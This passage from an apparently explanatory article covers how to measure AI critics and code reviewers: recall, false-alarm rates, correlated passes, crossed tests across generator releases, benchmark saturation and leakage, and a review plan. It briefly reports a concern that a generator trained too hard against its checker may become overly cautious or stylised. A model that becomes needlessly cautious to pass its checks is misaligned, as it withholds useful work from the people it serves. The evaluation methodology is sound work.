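| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | 60 minutes | 600 minutes |
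|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 80% | 5% | 14% | −50 hours | 670 hours |
| Any of eight passes | Over 99.9% | 34% | 3% | −741 hours | 159 hours |
| At least two of eight | Over 99.9% | 5.7% | 15% | −50 hours | 850 hours |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 72% | 52 hours | 628 hours |

When errors do little harm, confirmation by a second pass is the only rule worth using. When they do serious harm, requiring two reports out of eight works best. Rejecting an output on any single report works worst in both cases, because developers would have to check more than 3,400 reports to find 100 errors. The table leaves out computing costs, and any two reports on the same output count as confirming each other. Requiring them to name the same flaw would remove more false alarms.

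Bugbot, the code reviewer from the editor company Cursor, used confirming passes at launch. It ran eight passes over each code change, with the parts in a different order each time, and grouped similar findings. According to the full procedure quoted in the forum post *Bug bot efficiency*, it then dropped findings that only one pass had reported, and a separate model checked the rest for false positives, much like the meta-verifier for mathematical proofs.

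### When passes make the same mistakes

In practice, passes are far from independent. Kong and colleagues measured their proof checker on 94 held-out proofs before and after adding the eight-pass rule. Recall, counting verdicts only, rose from 77% to 85%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 18.6% to 20.6%. If the passes had been independent, recall would have risen to almost 100% and the false-alarm rate to about 81%, so the passes evidently gave the same verdict most of the time.

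This made the rule less powerful but much less harmful. The checker flagged faulty proofs about 4.1 times as often as correct ones both before and after the change, so its precision at any given base rate stayed about the same while it caught more errors. At a 1% base rate, that precision would be only 4%.

Huang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces. On 1,000 proofs from a benchmark of olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini's recall rose from about 66% to 82%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 15%. Majority voting barely helped, because usually only a minority of passes catch a difficult error. When the researchers reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms by hand, 10 pointed to critical errors that the benchmark's labels had missed, and 4 were nonsense. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20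 were nonsense, so how often this rule wrongly flags a correct proof depends heavily on the critic.

Extra passes sometimes find almost no additional errors. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested GPT-5.5 on 16 attempts at research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. One pass over the whole proof found 54% of them, and repeating it hardly changed that figure. Their method, which rewrites a proof as separate modules and then checks each one, found 66% in one run and 71% with repeats.

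Correlation does more damage to confirming passes, because a false alarm that both passes share gets through. If *p* is the chance that one pass flags an output and *c* is the correlation between the passes, the chance that both flag it is *p*² + *c* *p*(1 − *p*). For the critic in the running example at a 1% base rate:

| Correlation | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |
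| 0.21 | 67% | 1.2% | 35% |
| 0.56 | 73% | 2.9% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 14% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had models choose the better of two answers and measured how often they made the same mistakes. The average correlation between errors was 0.21 among ten judges built on small open models. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each comes from a different company. Correlations between critics' false alarms could be higher or lower than these, but at 0.56, confirming reports with a second pass would leave precision just below the 21% needed in the 60-minute example.

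Hossain and colleagues translate correlation into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *c*)

This makes the ten small judges worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three large ones worth 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

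A second critic should therefore make different mistakes from the first. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a large and a small model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so requiring one of them to confirm each report would discard many real errors. An evaluator can test whether requiring confirmation is worthwhile by running both critics on the same planted errors and clean controls and counting how often they agree on each.

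### Which mistake matters more

Trębacz and colleagues choose a different balance for each of two uses of a critic. For a reviewer that people use, they put precision first and accept somewhat lower recall, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. For automatic checks during training, they put recall first and accept more false alarms. Nobody has to read the reports from these checks, and the checks can use extra information about the task, which removes the need to infer what a developer wanted.

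The case for favoring precision in everyday review is strong when errors do little harm, but it weakens as the harm grows. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. With the third generator, requiring two independent reports would leave 36 errors per 10,000 outputs unreported, compared with 20 for a single pass.

The case for recall in training also depends on the base rate. If a check rejects an output whenever any of eight independent passes flags it, it penalises about 2,400 correct outputs from the first generator along with 3,000 faulty ones. With the third generator, it penalises about 3,300 correct outputs and only 100 faulty ones. Random false alarms mostly add noise, but if the critic consistently flags a valid way of writing code, training will discourage it. Trębacz and colleagues mention a related danger, that a generator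 trained too hard to pass its checker may become overly cautious or stylised.

### Why acting on a comment doesn't prove it was right

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by its coding agent, Codex. According to Trębacz and colleagues, 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. They also report that over 80% of reactions to comments are positive.

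These figures are valuable because they come from real use, but none of them measures the reviewer's precision. An author may accept a wrong or trivial suggestion because it's easier than arguing, especially if Codex makes the edit. They may also ignore a correct comment or leave the problem for later. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people care less about changes they didn't write.

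A 36% comment rate would also be far too high for a generator with serious errors in 1% of its outputs. Even if the reviewer caught every error, at most one in 36 of the changes it commented on could contain one. Either serious errors are much more common than 1% in Codex's changes, or many of the comments people act on are about less serious problems.

Cursor goes further and treats comments that nobody acted on as false positives. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao compares AI review products by resolution rate, the share of comments that a language model judged to have been addressed by the time the change was merged. Cursor's own Bugbot scored 78% and Codex 45%. OpenAI's overall figure for its reviewer is 52.7%. The products reviewed different code for different people, so the ranking may partly reflect who uses them.

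The same action rate can correspond to very different precision. If authors act on 90% of correct comments and 20% of wrong ones, an action rate of 46% means 37% of comments are right. If they act on 60% of correct comments and 10% of wrong ones, the same rate means 72% are right. To find out which case is closer to the truth, reviewers have to check a random sample of the comments that authors acted on and another of the comments they ignored.

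## Comparing critics across generator generations

Suppose a team reports one recall figure with each release. It was 75% with the old generator, and it is 60% with the new one, although the team has also updated the critic. The critic seems to have got worse. But the critic and the errors have both changed, and separating the two takes a crossed test, in which the old and new critics each read the errors of both generators:

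| | Old generator's errors | New generator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old critic | 75% | 45% |
| New critic | 85% | 60% |

The new critic scores higher than the old one on both sets, by 10 points on the old errors and 15 on the new ones. The headline number still fell by 15 points because the new errors are much harder, by 30 points for the old critic and 25 for the new one. The critic's gain depends on which errors the team uses, so the part of the fall due to the generator has no single value, and the team should report both critics' scores on both sets.

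Precision would have been even more misleading. If the base rate of errors fell from 10% to 1% and both critics had a 5% false-alarm rate, precision would drop from 63% with the old critic to 11% with the new one. With the old critic still in use, it would drop further, to 8%.

A change in the labelling or scoring standard can also look like a change in the critic. Kong and colleagues scored critics of mathematical proofs on the verdict alone, then on whether they also gave the right reason and location. The stricter rule lowered average recall by 12.3 points. If a team adopted that rule between releases, it could cause most of a 15-point fall in recall, even if the critic and the errors stayed the same.

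### Comparing the critics item by item

Both critics should read the same items, with the same prompt, tools and limit on comments. The evaluator can then count the errors that only one of them caught. Suppose the new set has 200 errors, of which the old critic catches 90 and the new one 120. If the critics read different samples of 200 errors, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be almost 10 points. If they read the same 200, and the new critic catches 40 errors that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one caught, the margin would be under 7 points.

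Those 10 lost errors matter in their own right, because a team may have relied on the old critic to catch them. On CRBugBench, the benchmark of past bugs, Yang and colleagues found that some switches between models produced a net gain but also regressions of 8.9%, while switching to Claude Opus 5 produced regressions of at most 1.2%. Critics with similar totals can also make very different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked agents' work against written criteria. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

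How the evaluator chooses the errors can favour one critic. If the new set contains only planted errors that the old critic missed, the new critic will look like a bigger improvement than it is. The evaluator should filter the errors against both critics or neither.

A critic may also share weaknesses with the generator it comes from. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking worked best when the critic came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

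If each critic in the table above is built on the generator of its own release, this weakness lowers the 75% and 60% figures but not the other two. The test would then exaggerate the new critic's gain on old errors and understate its gain on new ones. Four cells are too few to distinguish this effect from other explanations. A full grid of models like the one Jin and colleagues used could distinguish them, but adding a third critic from another company takes less work.

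### What crossed studies have found

Zhou and colleagues published a much larger crossed test in September 2025. Fifteen models each answered 4,444 problems from twelve benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each then judged answers from all fifteen. The critics gave only verdicts, so recall here means the share of wrong answers they rejected.

In mathematics, the critic Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Qwen3-32B belongs to the critic's family, which may explain part of the drop. But nearly every critic's recall generally fell as generators got stronger, in all three subject areas.

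A weak generator fails on many easy problems that a strong one always solves, so comparing recall on all their errors would confuse differences between the problems with differences between the answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured recall only on problems for which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer. They drew one wrong answer per generator for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Because the problems are the same for every generator, the fall in recall must come from the answers. However, even the strongest generator sometimes fails on these problems, so the percentages don't show how often critics catch a weak generator's ordinary errors.

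The proposed cause of the fall in recall is that stronger generators make fewer surface errors, which Zhou and colleagues define as self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and answers that stop before reaching a conclusion. They used a model to look for these errors in 98,782 wrong answers and found that the errors became less common as generators improved. A strong generator might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, leaving the critic no contradiction to notice. The decline in surface errors is consistent with the fall in recall, but this doesn't establish how much of the fall it causes.

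Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues suggest that when a generator checks its own work, it probably removes the errors that are easiest to find before a critic sees the output. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Critics in the study by Zhou and colleagues also accepted a larger share of correct answers when the generator was strong. False alarms may therefore become rarer with a new generator even as recall falls, so the evaluator has to remeasure both. The advantage of a strong critic (GPT-4o) over a weak one (Qwen2.5-7B) also shrank with stronger generators, so a lead measured on an older generator's errors may be smaller on a newer one's.

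These fifteen models are old by now, and all except GPT-4o were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues saw the same decline with two critics that reason at length before answering and with a 235-billion-parameter model, but current critics are far stronger than any of these. The study is good evidence that errors from better generators are harder to catch, but it is a poor guide to how much recall a current critic will lose.

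Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran a test closer to the two-by-two table. They trained one copy of a model to judge answers from older, weaker generators and another to judge answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge then saw pairs of answers to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one whichever came first. These are the scores for Mistral-24B with one training method, on problems that neither judge had seen in training:

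| | Older generators' answers | Newer generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Judge trained on newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on older answers scored 71.4% on older answers, and the judge trained on newer answers scored 71.1% on newer ones. Comparing only these two scores would hide the effect of the new training data, which raised accuracy on newer answers by 5.9 points and lowered it on older ones by 2.9. In every combination of model and training method tested, judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and training on newer answers helped. The losses were smaller on general-knowledge questions than on mathematics. The scores measure choices between two answers, so they can't be read as recall.

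*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, tests 29 critics on stronger generators. It collected solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of them. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, 780 of which were wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on an older benchmark, ProcessBench, but scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker critics marked nearly every step as correct.

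The two benchmarks differ in more than their generators, so the drop from 78.3 to 37.3 can't be attributed to any one difference. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, and it counts a step as wrong if the step relies on an earlier mistake or on a claim the solution hasn't justified. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Hard2Verify's solutions are also much longer than those in ProcessBench, which takes its problems from public test sets that a critic may have seen in training.

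Comparisons within *Hard2Verify* are cleaner because the three generators worked on the same pool of problems. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct, and its errors were the easiest to catch for all three critics in the comparison. GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's errors were harder to catch.

### Rising scores on old bugs

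Between February and July 2026, the best critic's top five findings went from catching 47.7% of CRBugBench bugs (Claude Opus 4.6) to 71.9% (Claude Opus 5). This doesn't contradict the crossed studies, because Yang and colleagues changed the critic and kept the bugs the same (like moving down a column of the two-by-two table). The headline drop in *Hard2Verify* and the fall from 68% to 17% come from changing the errors while keeping the same critic (like moving along a row).

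Part of the rise in recall comes from longer reviews, since Opus 4.6 averaged only a little over two findings per review. If only the top finding counts, recall rose from 36% to 42%. Leakage is a less likely explanation, because newer models also did better on the private codebases. Even so, a critic can gain 24 points on past bugs and still catch a smaller share of the next generator's errors.

### What to keep and what to renew

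An evaluator needs a frozen set of errors to track the critic over time, and a new set to measure how well it catches the current generator's errors. At each release, the evaluator should run both the old and new critics on both sets.

When critics are tested on the frozen set, the rest of the set-up should also stay the same, including the prompt, the tools, the number of comments that count and the model that matches comments to known errors. Rerunning the old critic helps check this. If its score has changed by more than it normally does between runs, something in the set-up has changed, and the evaluator should find out what before comparing critics. It helps to save each critic's full comments as well as its scores, because a company may withdraw the model behind an old critic.

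Frozen sets become less useful over time because of saturation and leakage. A set is saturated when nearly every critic catches nearly every error. If the old critic finds 240 of 250 errors and the new one finds 245, chance or a few wrong labels could explain the difference. Leakage occurs when a newer model has seen the items or their answers in training. A critic may then recognise a bug it would not otherwise have found.

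SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that models have to fix, shows both. It tests generators, but a frozen set for critics can fail in the same way. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole set, so a model that fixed every issue could have scored as low as 84%. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which could raise their scores.

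The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It also notes that in February 2026 it made major changes to its scaffold, the software through which models work on the tasks. A jump in scores at that point could come from the scaffold change alone.

To detect leakage, an evaluator can keep part of the frozen set private, or write new items of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the critic does worse on them. Using recent material helps only for a while. *Hard2Verify* used competition problems from 2024 onwards, and these may well be in the training data of a critic trained in late 2026.

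Old labels also need rechecking, because a better critic will expose mistakes in them. Suppose the frozen set has 200 supposed errors, and the new critic catches 170 of them. Reviewers recheck the 30 it missed and find that 10 of those outputs contain no error. The new critic's recall rises from 85% to 89% (170 of 190). The old critic caught 150 and also missed those 10, so its recall rises from 75% to 79%. If the reviewers had dropped all 30 disputed items, the new critic's recall would have been 100%.

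*Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically generated checks for agents' work, sensibly requires that whenever an item's intended label disagrees with the official verdict, a person decides which is wrong. Nobody may simply drop the item. For critics, reviewers should check every error that either critic missed, plus a random sample of those both caught, because a critic can also flag an error that isn't there. They should then score both critics on the corrected labels.

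A reference solution makes this checking easier. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), Wu and Raghunathan report that a model often located a flaw it had struggled to find alone when it also saw a correct solution. They used this to train critics without human labels. After they trained the generator to be stronger, they trained a new critic starting from it, and the method still helped. A team can therefore retrain the critic, as well as update the test, when the generator improves.

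### A plan for 2,000 items

Suppose a new generator makes serious errors in about 1% of its outputs, and the team can review 2,000 items. The margins below are for a critic with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, which is stricter than the critic in the running example.

| Part | Items | What it measures | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that match the new generator's mistakes | 250 | Recall on planted errors | 80%, within about 5 points |
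| Clean controls from the new generator | 1,000 | False-alarm rate | 1%, within about 0.6 points |
| Random outputs from ordinary work | 750 | Base rate, and a check on the planted errors | Seven or eight natural errors |

The 250 planted errors are enough to compare two critics and to detect a large change in recall, but too few to measure recall precisely for each type of error. With 50 errors of each of the five types, the margin of error on each type's recall is about 11 points. Even with a narrower margin, results on planted errors can't show that the critic catches natural errors equally often.

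The 1,000 controls show how often the critic objects to correct work, but not which errors it misses. They are worth including only if they take less work to check than random outputs, for example because reviewers have already approved them for another purpose. If reviewers have to read 1,000 fresh outputs in full, it is better to treat them and the other 750 as one random sample, which would supply about 1,730 controls and 17 or 18 natural errors for the same effort.

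Reviewers should label the 750 random outputs without seeing the critic's comments. This takes 625 hours at the fifty minutes per answer that McAleese and colleagues recorded. Finding anywhere from 3 to 13 natural errors would be unsurprising. If reviewers find eight, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 0.5% to 2.1%. Combining this with the other two parts gives a projected precision of 46%, with an interval of roughly 25% to 70%.

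Eight errors are too few to measure recall precisely. If the critic catches six of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%. Getting the 62 natural errors needed for a 10-point margin would take about eight samples of this size, and the team may have released another generator by then. This sample can still reveal a serious mismatch with the planted set.

Running the old critic on all 2,000 items and both critics on the frozen set completes the crossed test. This takes more computing but little extra reviewing, because most of the labels already exist.

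The team should decide before the test which results would make it act. Each sign of an outdated planted set listed earlier is a reason to plant new errors. For this plan, the team can also decide to plant new errors if the critic catches three or fewer of the eight natural errors. If the critic's recall on natural errors were 80%, this would happen only about 1% of the time. It would catch four or fewer about 6% of the time, so if it catches exactly four, the team should review more random outputs before planting new errors.

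A new threshold depends on how much harm errors and false alarms do. In the earlier example, where a correct report saves 60 minutes, reports are worth making on average only if more than about 21% of them are right. With 80% recall and a 1% base rate, the critic falls below that when its false-alarm rate passes about 3%, or 30 false alarms on the 1,000 controls. The team should then raise the confidence a report needs before developers see it.

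The same can happen because the generator has improved again. If the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, the average report stops being worthwhile when the base rate falls below about 0.34%. Two or fewer natural errors among the 750 random outputs would suggest this, since a generator with a 1% base rate would produce that few only about 2% of the time. Before raising the threshold, the team should check a sample of the critic's reports on the new generator's work to measure precision directly.
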